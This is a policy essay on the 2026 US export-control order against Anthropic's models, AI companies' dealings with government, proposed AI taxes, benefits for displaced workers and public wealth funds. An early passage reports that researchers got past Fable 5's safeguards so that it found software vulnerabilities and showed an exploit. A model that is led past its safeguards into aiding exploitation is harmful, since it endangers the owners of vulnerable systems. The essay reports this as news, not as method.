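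The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June was based on export-control law, unlike the Pentagon's designations. That law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

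The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same in tests. If so, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found that the abilities described in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge.

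Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Wingrove and Metz saw (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

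In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. No statute required any of this. The same week, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers after only a request from the administration.

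Anthropic objected to the procedure. In a statement on 12 June, it called for one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this order met none of those standards. The letter had given no details of the security concern. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, complained on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Anthropic's models was letting high-end chips go to China.

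### What companies ask of the state

AI companies want electricity above all. Anthropic asks the government to speed up permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants and for long-distance power lines. It has promised to pay for the power lines and substations its own data centres need and to cover any rise in electricity prices they cause, and it says other companies should do the same.

AI companies also want the government as a customer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1, a price that makes sense only as a way to win later business. On its policy page, Anthropic urges democracies to adopt AI faster than authoritarian states do, which fits its geopolitical argument and would also increase its sales.

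Requests for financing are more controversial. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference on 5 November 2025 that a government "backstop" could help to finance the company's spending on chips. She withdrew the word within hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. But in late October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer loans or guarantees to manufacturers of equipment for the electricity grid. Altman's denial therefore covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, not the public money the company had sought to make them cheaper.

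A government loan guarantee can be worth a lot to a company even if the government never pays out. If a company borrows $10 billion at 9 percent, it pays $900 million a year in interest. Lenders might accept 6 percent if taxpayers promised to repay them in a default, saving the company $300 million a year. Taxpayers would carry the risk but would have no rights to income or control unless the government demanded a fee or shares in return.

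Such support also makes it harder for a company to refuse the state. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, dropped Claude from its AI platform as soon as Trump announced the ban. A company that also relied on federal loan guarantees would have had more to lose.

### Who should decide about a lawful use

The case for the government is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the argument more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". The concern is real and applies to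 executives of every political view. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

The case for the company is that a use can be lawful even if no legislature has approved it. Congress hasn't forbidden agencies to have AI compile profiles of millions of Americans from data they buy, but it has never voted to allow it. Government lawyers often decide in secret what the law allows, and the people under surveillance may never find out. A developer also knows more than its customers about how its model fails. If every supplier has to accept every lawful use, democracies lose one of the checks that are supposed to make them safer holders of AI than their rivals.

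The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeals hearing that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A contractual restriction leaves the government free to use another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The government's objection is much stronger against a rule that officers must phone a company for permission during an operation, because they cannot change suppliers in the middle of a battle. It would also be stronger if only one company could supply the model.

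Neither point justifies barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. But a company's refusal protects the public only from that company's models, as became clear when OpenAI reached an agreement within hours. Congress could forbid both uses or permit them with safeguards, and its decision would apply to whichever model the Pentagon bought.

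## Taxes on AI and income for displaced workers

Congress also decides how much tax AI companies pay and what help people get if AI takes their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic both published ideas on these questions in 2026, partly because they expect AI to reduce the share of national income that workers earn. Both are much vaguer about taxes, some of which they would have to pay, than about safety testing.

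### How AI could weaken the tax base

The US federal government raises about three quarters of its revenue from taxes on labour, according to the economists Korinek and Lockwood in *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of the total and individual income taxes 49 percent, and only about a fifth of individual income tax revenue comes from business and investment income. OpenAI warned in April that if AI moves income from wages to profits, the shift could "erode the tax base that funds core programs" such as Social Security, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*.

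Suppose a government taxes labour income at 25 percent and capital income, such as profits and dividends, at 12 percent. AI then raises output by a fifth, while labour's share falls from 60 to 40 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 |
| Labour income | 60 | 48 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72 |
| Tax on labour at 25% | 15 | 12 |
| Tax on capital at 12% | 4.8 | 8.64 |
| Total revenue | 19.8 | 20.64 |
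| Revenue as a share of output | 19.8% | 17.2% |

The government collects slightly more money than before, but workers as a group earn a fifth less, so more of them will need help. To collect 19.8 percent of the larger output, the government would need 23.76. Labour tax supplies 12 of that, and raising the other 11.76 would require a tax rate of about 16.3 percent on capital, still well below the rate on labour.

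A 20-point fall in labour's share is more drastic than most forecasts. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a model from September 2026, projects a fall from about 60 percent to 59.4, 56.1 or 45.2 percent by 2030, depending on how far AI advances. In the most extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. At the tax rates above, revenue would then be almost a fifth higher in dollars than without AI, but it would fall to 17.9 percent of output just when more people needed support.

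### Five kinds of tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a water fee for data centres to a tax on robotaxis, and also includes public ownership, which is not a tax. Five kinds of tax come up most often in AI companies' own documents.

| Tax on | What the government taxes | Who probably bears the cost | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | A company's income after expenses | Mostly shareholders, partly workers | Book the profit in a low-tax country |
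| Capital gains | The rise in an asset's value, usually when the owner sells | Owners of shares and other assets | Keep the shares and borrow against them |
| Consumption | What households buy | Consumers, with poorer ones paying a larger part of their income | Disguise private purchases as business expenses |
| Automated labour (a "robot tax") | Machines or software that do a worker's job | Firms that automate, and their customers | Relabel the software or send the work abroad |
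| AI use (including a token tax) | Tokens, computing time or AI revenue | AI users and the people who buy from them | Run an open-weight model privately |

A profit tax may raise little from AI companies for a while even after they stop losing money, because American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of later profits. AI companies could also shift profits easily, since their most valuable assets are software and model weights, which a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own on paper. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a remedy proposed by the tax expert David Gamage, which would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one business and divide its profit among countries by where its customers are. A country with a quarter of the company's sales would then tax a quarter of its worldwide profit, wherever the company booked it.

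A capital gains tax can raise money from investors in AI companies before the companies make any profit. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wants to use this tax to help pay for exempting people who earn less than $100,000 from federal income tax, Fortune (2026) reports. But shareholders owe the tax only when they choose to sell, and if they die first, under American law their heirs don't owe it on gains made before the death.

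The difficulty with a robot tax is deciding what counts as a robot. A bank that replaces 50 clerks with software has clearly automated their work, but a new online bank might use the same software without ever having employed clerks. A tax on dismissals would favour the new bank, and a tax on all labour-saving software would cover even spreadsheets.

AI use is easier to measure, since many providers already charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (*Position*, 2026) define token taxes as surcharges on model use at the point of sale, and argue that governments could enforce them through existing oversight of computing power. But tokens are a poor unit for a tax, since companies split the same text into different numbers of them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* adds that coding agents use more tokens per request than chatbots, without necessarily getting more work done. A percentage tax on AI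 revenue would avoid both problems, though it would still miss a company that runs a free model on its own computers.

Some members of Congress want taxes on AI now. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading proponent and describes plans ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on data centres' energy use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment.

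### What OpenAI wrote in April

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. In *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*, City AM reported that the paper proposed a robot tax, while Fortune wrote that it only "floats" one.

In the sentence that CFO Dive and another article in Fortune (2026) both print, OpenAI writes that policymakers "could" rely more on capital, through "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", corporate income taxes or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and also by "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI therefore suggested that governments look into a robot tax, but did not recommend one. Its one-line version of the idea, in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, mentions capital and "AI-driven gains" but not automated labour. The web page for the paper, OpenAI's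 *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls all the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay, points out that OpenAI does not say what it would pay, when, or at what rate. The only money it offered was research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own products. The criticism is fair because, although Congress sets tax rates, OpenAI could have named one it would accept.

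OpenAI would first make existing benefit programmes, such as unemployment insurance, work reliably. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, a temporary package of cash, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits would then start automatically when measures of disruption crossed set thresholds, and end when conditions settled. Congress would not have to pass an emergency law in the middle of a crisis to start these benefits. But OpenAI does not specify the measures or the thresholds, or say who would pay.

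Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues for programmes that help all workers, because earlier re-employment schemes failed by being too narrow. If a company lays off a marketing assistant after a merger, a fall in sales and the purchase of an AI tool, nobody may be able to prove that the tool caused the layoff.

The paper also suggests letting workers keep their benefits when they change employers and creating a "family benefit" that recognises unpaid care as valuable work. Employers and unions would test a 32-hour week at full pay without reducing output, which would require people who now work 40 hours to produce 25 percent more per hour. OpenAI expects displaced workers to find jobs in child care, elder care, education and health. The critical essay's objection is that public programmes pay for much of this care, so these jobs would depend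 on the same tax revenue that OpenAI expects to weaken.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework on 10 June and tied its proposals to the US unemployment rate, which was then 4.3 percent. The framework separates measures Anthropic supports from those it thinks may become necessary.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic recommends | What it only names as a candidate |
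|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers; training grants; easier entry to licensed jobs; better job matching | Nothing |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically; aid for hard-hit industries; monthly payments to people without other benefits | Nothing |
| Above historical peaks | Still longer unemployment insurance; larger wage insurance; more public spending on care and community work | Higher capital gains tax; consumption taxes; levies on AI use; taxes on the digital sector; universal basic income; AI wealth funds; shares for workers |

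Wage insurance supports people who find new jobs at lower pay. If a worker loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic reports that an American scheme got people back to work and paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. It acknowledges that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging, that the evidence on government retraining is mixed, and that job-matching systems have had modest effects.

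The main proposal if unemployment reaches 10 percent is longer unemployment insurance, which has better support. Anthropic cites research showing that extended benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession and the COVID pandemic. A 1970 programme already extends benefits when unemployment is high, but it can start late and works unevenly across states. Many states run their payments on old computer systems that struggled in the pandemic, so Anthropic wants to modernise those systems first.

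Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to slow job losses at this level, provided they applied to every firm. This is a notable concession from a company that sells automation, but the threshold is high. Monthly unemployment has reached 10 percent in only three periods since the Second World War: the early 1980s, October 2009, and the spring and summer of 2020.

Anthropic makes only tentative recommendations for unemployment above historical peaks (the Depression peak was about 25 percent). It wants benefits to move gradually towards a common floor, because it becomes hard to justify paying people in proportion to a wage they lost years ago. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" on new taxes and basic income, although it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

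The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, therefore goes further than the framework does. It fits Amodei's essay better. He proposes measures such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, employed or not) if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Amodei commits himself to more than his company does here, as he does on the power to block a model.

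A basic income would need a far larger tax base than today's AI companies. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. The critical essay on OpenAI put the company's annualised revenue at $25 billion in April. A 10 percent levy on that would raise $2.5 billion, or about $9 a year for each adult. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, however, capital income is about $24 trillion, and an extra tax of 13 percentage points on all of it would cover the cost if the tax did not drive investment away. A basic income on this scale would therefore depend on taxing capital in general, and taxes on AI use could pay for only a small part of it.

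### The other developers

None of the other large American developers appears to have published a comparable plan. Google's white paper on AI governance is about standards and safety. Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional, but this is a prediction rather than a tax policy. In January 2026 Microsoft made a narrower promise that is easier to check, saying it would not ask local governments to cut property taxes for its data centres. That protects the budgets of the towns that host them but does not help office workers elsewhere who lose their jobs to AI.

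### Which taxes suit which stage

The most systematic guide to these options is Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and later helped to build its economic model. Anthropic had no input into the tax research.)

The analysis separates the normal return on an investment from economic rent, any return beyond what the investor needed to go ahead. Suppose a company would build a data centre for a return of 8 percent but earns 20 percent because it has few competitors. A tax on the extra 12 percentage points would not change its decision to build, but a tax that cut into the first 8 might. Governments should therefore tax rents heavily, although in practice it is hard to distinguish rents from a reward for taking a risk.

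Korinek and Lockwood describe a first stage in which AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes during this stage. A constant 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as taking 20 percent of wages and 20 percent of existing wealth, because anyone who spends $100 gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. The tax therefore reaches people who live off AI shares and earn no wages. On its own, it would fall hardest on the poor, so they suggest combining it with payments to households or taxing heavy spenders at higher rates.

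Token taxes fit this stage only if businesses are exempt. If a parts maker, a carmaker and a dealer each pay a token tax, all three taxes end up in the price of the car, and each firm has a reason to use less AI than would be efficient. But the exemption would remove most of the revenue. Windfall Trust cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from other software calling its models, rather than from subscriptions, and those calls are mostly business use.

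A value-added tax (VAT), which covers nearly everything households buy, would still raise money when a consumer bought the car. The theory therefore supports a VAT more strongly than a special tax on AI. The United States is the only one of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, without a national VAT.

The second stage is much more speculative. AI systems would run businesses on their own and reinvest most of what they produced, leaving governments little to tax in wages or human spending. Robot and compute taxes would then make sense as a way to collect part of the machines' growing capital. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If AI systems held resources worth 100, people would take 4 that year and leave 96 to grow. The rate rises to about 11 percent if the model assumes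 rapid growth and a different willingness to wait, so the 4 percent figure is an illustration, not a target.

One argument for taxing robots early is that a tax on technology that replaces workers can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive, as Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have shown. This works only while human labour is valuable. A robot tax could therefore be useful now for steering technology and much later for raising revenue, but a poor choice in between.

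### The case against taxing AI early

The main objection is that early taxes would slow the growth that is supposed to pay for everything else. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing hardware now to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects to OpenAI's plan on similar grounds, citing Cato Institute research that links higher corporate tax rates to less research spending and fewer patents. It also argues that higher capital gains taxes discourage investment in start-ups. These are good reasons to be careful with taxes on investment, but they are much weaker objections to a tax on rents.

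Companies can also move, so a state that taxes computing power may lose the next data centre to a neighbour. Relocation is a weaker objection to a tax on sales to consumers, because that tax applies wherever the servers are.

Governments can avoid the problem of defining a robot by changing the tax breaks they already give. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* includes a complaint from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, that American firms can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers. Sharfuddin would make training fully deductible. Congress could also spread the deduction for AI systems over several years. South Korea took this second approach with its 2017 "robot tax", which reduced a tax break for automation.

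### Whether displacement has begun

The signs of displacement so far are clearest among people starting their careers. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. They found that employment for this group had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Anthropic's own research also suggests weaker growth in entry-level jobs. Neither finding proves that AI is the only cause, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

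However, Windfall Trust describes research by Ramp and Revelio Labs, two business-data companies, which found that firms that used AI heavily expanded their workforces, including early-career staff, by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing firms may simply buy more AI along with everything else. The heavy users may also be taking business from shrinking competitors, in which case total employment might not rise.

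Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace more than 9 percent of American workers over a ten-year transition. If so, job losses could be spread out enough that unemployment never reaches Anthropic's upper tiers.

### The case against waiting for high unemployment

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 95 people in a labour force of 100 have jobs, the rate is 5 percent. If five of those workers then lose their jobs and give up looking, only 90 people have jobs, but the rate rises only to 5.3 percent. Windfall Trust argues that hiring and labour force participation may be better measures, since many of the people AI affects may never get a first job or may drop out of the labour force. Anthropic also wants governments to watch participation, wages and labour's share of income, but it keeps unemployment as the main trigger.

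The weakness of that choice is that, in Anthropic's own model, AI could change the economy a great deal without raising unemployment to the level at which the company would expand unemployment insurance. In the model's middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls by almost four percentage points. Most Americans in Anthropic's August survey expected something close to this, and their answers implied unemployment of only about 5 percent.

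Taxes also take longer to set up than benefits. A national VAT would need new rules and collection systems, which is why Korinek and Lockwood want governments to build that capacity before they need the money. Congress could now pass a tax that rises only as labour's share falls. In the example at the start, the rate on capital would rise from 12 percent to 16.3 percent as labour's share fell from 60 percent to 40 percent. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and statisticians often revise their estimates of it, so such a law would need to use an average over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic both want benefits that expand automatically, but neither has proposed a tax that rises automatically, so payments could start before Congress had agreed how to fund them.

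## Public shares in AI companies

A tax on profits raises little from AI companies that are losing money. Several proposals from 2026 suggest that the public could still own shares in them. Most rely on a public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund), a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the state.

A government that wants such a fund must decide how to get the shares. Companies can donate them, or the government can take them as a tax or buy them. Only buying uses public money. The shares can come with or without voting rights. The manager can be a finance ministry, an independent board, or a bank that keeps an account for each citizen. Some managers interfere in companies more than others. Fortune (2025) contrasts Norway's fund, a fairly passive investor, with Singapore's Temasek, which sometimes owns companies outright. The fund can pay out a fixed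 percentage each year or an amount that politicians agree on. It can hold a few AI companies or thousands of varied businesses, and a fund with only a few AI companies would lose much more if AI shares crashed.

### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. On their illustrative scale, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output. It would give 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above 10 percent.

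World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with $200 billion in profits would therefore give away 1 percent of the top $80 billion, or $800 million. With $2 trillion in profits, it would owe about $171 billion. A company still making losses would owe nothing, so signing the promise early on would cost it little.

The promise may be just as easy to drop once it looks expensive. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and committed anything above the cap to its nonprofit. In October 2025 it abolished the cap and instead gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company. The foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* still lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" and public wealth funds among the proposals worth studying.

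### Four designs from 2026

In its April paper on industrial policy, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the Free Press Journal. AI companies would provide part of the money, To Vima reports. OpenAI did not say how much it would contribute, who would run the fund or whether its shares would carry voting rights.

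A more specific offer followed. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported on 2 July that OpenAI might donate 5 percent of the company to the US government, though the talks were "very preliminary". OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. Press reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no indication that any of them had agreed. It also cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

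President Trump seemed enthusiastic, promising in June that "the public will become very rich" (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Vice President JD Vance indicated the same month that the White House would support owning shares in AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Neither the White House nor OpenAI appears to have announced a deal since.

Anthropic prefers capital accounts, investment accounts that the government opens for individuals and seeds with money or shares. The United States already has a version, created by a 2025 law, in which the Treasury puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, then to everyone of working age. People could withdraw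 money to retrain or move. The accounts could also receive shares in AI companies, but Anthropic does not offer any of its own.

Only one of the four plans is a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (June 2026), introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent. It would make large AI companies issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of each company. The idea comes from the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*.

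| Design | Source of the shares | Votes | Manager | Payout | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Partly AI companies, on terms still open | Not stated | Not stated | Returns go directly to citizens | AI developers and businesses that use AI |
| Donated stake | A gift of about 5% | Not settled | Not settled; Trump accounts are one option | Not settled | OpenAI, and others if they agree |
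| Anthropic's accounts | Public money and possibly AI shares | Not stated | Individual accounts | Savings that people can draw on | The stock market, possibly with extra AI shares |
| Sanders's bill | A 50% tax paid in new shares | Full votes and board seats | A commission of seven | 5% of the fund's value a year | Companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales |

Sanders's bill lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund. This is accurate for OpenAI but overstates Anthropic's position, since Anthropic names such a fund only as a possible response if unemployment exceeds historical peaks.

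The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026), and it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first. According to Roll Call (2026), it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that the administration was working on a voluntary scheme instead. Congress does not appear to have extended the Trump accounts to adults either.

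### How the Sanders bill works

The bill would apply to more than chatbot companies. It covers data centres, AI chips and other computing hardware, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nvidia would owe half its shares, as would a large company that rents out data centres, even if it had never trained a model.

A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The public would then own half of Google's AI work, for example, but none of YouTube. That timetable seems unrealistic, given that AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982. The bill also bars any company with other lines of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this could force Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI.

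The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes as existing shareholders. If a founder held shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would get an equal number of those, so it would have half the votes as well as half the shares. Half the votes is usually enough to win, because some other shareholders never vote.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

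The president would appoint the seven commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, with no more than four from one party. Commissioners could not own AI shares and would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weaker than it looks, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two labour boards, who had similar protection, while they challenged their removal.

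Every year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value on payments to the public or on services such as health care, education and housing. Under the bill, these payouts must not require the sale of any shares. But Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash.

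Five percent of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects the fund to hold is $350 billion. To raise that from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would get the other half. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest regular share sales, dividends and borrowing against the fund. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would drop from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. The stake could still grow in value if share prices rose by more than about 5 percent a year, but the public would lose votes with each sale.

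### What a stake would be worth to each person

The table divides each stake among 340 million US residents. It uses Anthropic's reported valuation of $965 billion in June 2026.

| Holding | Total value | Per resident | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic | $48 billion | $142 | $6 | $7 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $483 billion | $1,420 | $57 | $71 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 | $1,030 |
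| Sanders's fund if share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $10,300 | $410 | $515 |

A company that gave the public 5 percent of its shares would give up a large sum, but each household would receive little. Universal Asset Owners values 5 percent of OpenAI at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If Anthropic gave the same percentage, the two stakes together would be worth $267 per resident and would pay each resident about $13 a year at a 5 percent payout.

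Paying OpenAI's gift only into children's accounts would give each of the country's roughly 73 million children about $580, but adults who lost their jobs to AI would get nothing. The accounts would also take a long time to grow. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 would be worth about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after 18. Anthropic says the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, so it wants them started early and combined with other support.

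Sanders's fund is far bigger because it takes half of each company and covers so many companies. At the valuations above, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic come to about $900 billion, or 13 percent of the fund's $7 trillion. Most of the rest would have to be stakes in chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of the big technology companies. The fund's yearly payment would be slightly more than a $1,000-a-month basic income pays in one month.

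Those payments would move with the stock market. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The Treasury would owe nobody any money, but if share prices halved, each resident's part of the fund would lose $10,300, and anyone who relied on the payment would lose half of it.

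The bill calculates the payment from month-end values over a single year. If prices halved in the middle of a year, the payment would fall from $1,030 to about $770 that year and $515 the next. With a five-year average, it would fall to about $980 and then $875. In that second year, the fund would be paying out 8.5 percent of its remaining value, which it could not keep up for long unless prices recovered.

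A good reason for a public fund to hold mostly AI shares is that if AI takes jobs because it works well, AI companies may become more valuable just as more people need help. But competition could make AI cheap, and much of the gain would then go to the businesses that use it. OpenAI's proposed fund would hold both kinds of company, so it would do better in that case than a fund with only AI shares.

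### Alaska, Norway and Intel

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund since 1977 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska fund's assets at more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

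Politics explains much of that drop. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year and divided it between dividends and public services. At the fund's present size, 5 percent is about $6,000 per resident. The 2025 dividend was roughly a sixth of that, and the rest went to public services. Sanders's bill leaves Congress to make the same choice each year, so the $1,000 payment his office advertises is not guaranteed.

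Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, Zuckerman writes. The government spends the fund's expected return, currently put at about 3 percent a year, through its ordinary budget rather than sending cheques to citizens. The fund buys shares only outside Norway, spreads them over thousands of companies, and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any of them. Norwegian regulators therefore have little effect on its value, and a crash in one industry does limited damage.

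Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that neither fund is a precedent for Sanders's plan, because Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders would reply that AI is also a public resource, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art and conversations. This is a better argument for making model developers pay something than for taking half of a chipmaker. It also does not justify giving the money only to Americans, when writers all over the world supplied the text.

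The closest American precedent is the government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker for about $8.9 billion, most of it grants Intel was already due to receive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most questions. By July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion.

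On paper that is a gain of at least $90 for every American, but nobody has received a payment. Fortune reports that income from the government's shareholdings goes back to the government with no set use. Chip shares in general rose strongly over the same period, so the gain doesn't show that the government is a good owner. The Intel stake shows that the government can make money as a passive shareholder, but even a profitable stake gives the public no dividend or say unless the terms provide for them.

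### The government as owner and regulator

Axios points out that if the government owned a stake in OpenAI, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The government also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and DeHaven doubts it can do all this neutrally as an owner.

The conflict depends heavily on the size of the stake. Suppose a new safety rule lowered AI share prices by 10 percent. A 5 percent holding in OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, or $13 per resident, which few politicians would notice. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by about $100. Voters would notice the smaller payment, and companies would tell them that the safety rule had caused it.

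Supporters can answer that the government already profits from the companies it regulates. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who describes the 21 percent corporate tax as a partnership in which the government takes a share of a company's profits and lets it use its losses to reduce later tax bills. Baker has proposed replacing the tax with shares in companies. The comparison partly holds, but the corporate tax applies to every industry, so the Treasury does not depend on the success of a few companies.

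Ownership could also make politicians more careful. Avi-Yonah expects voters to blame the government if a company it partly owns does serious harm, and he treats this as a risk that might put politicians off taking a stake. Once the government had a stake, fear of blame would give politicians a reason to prevent accidents, though probably a weaker one than a payment that voters can see every year.

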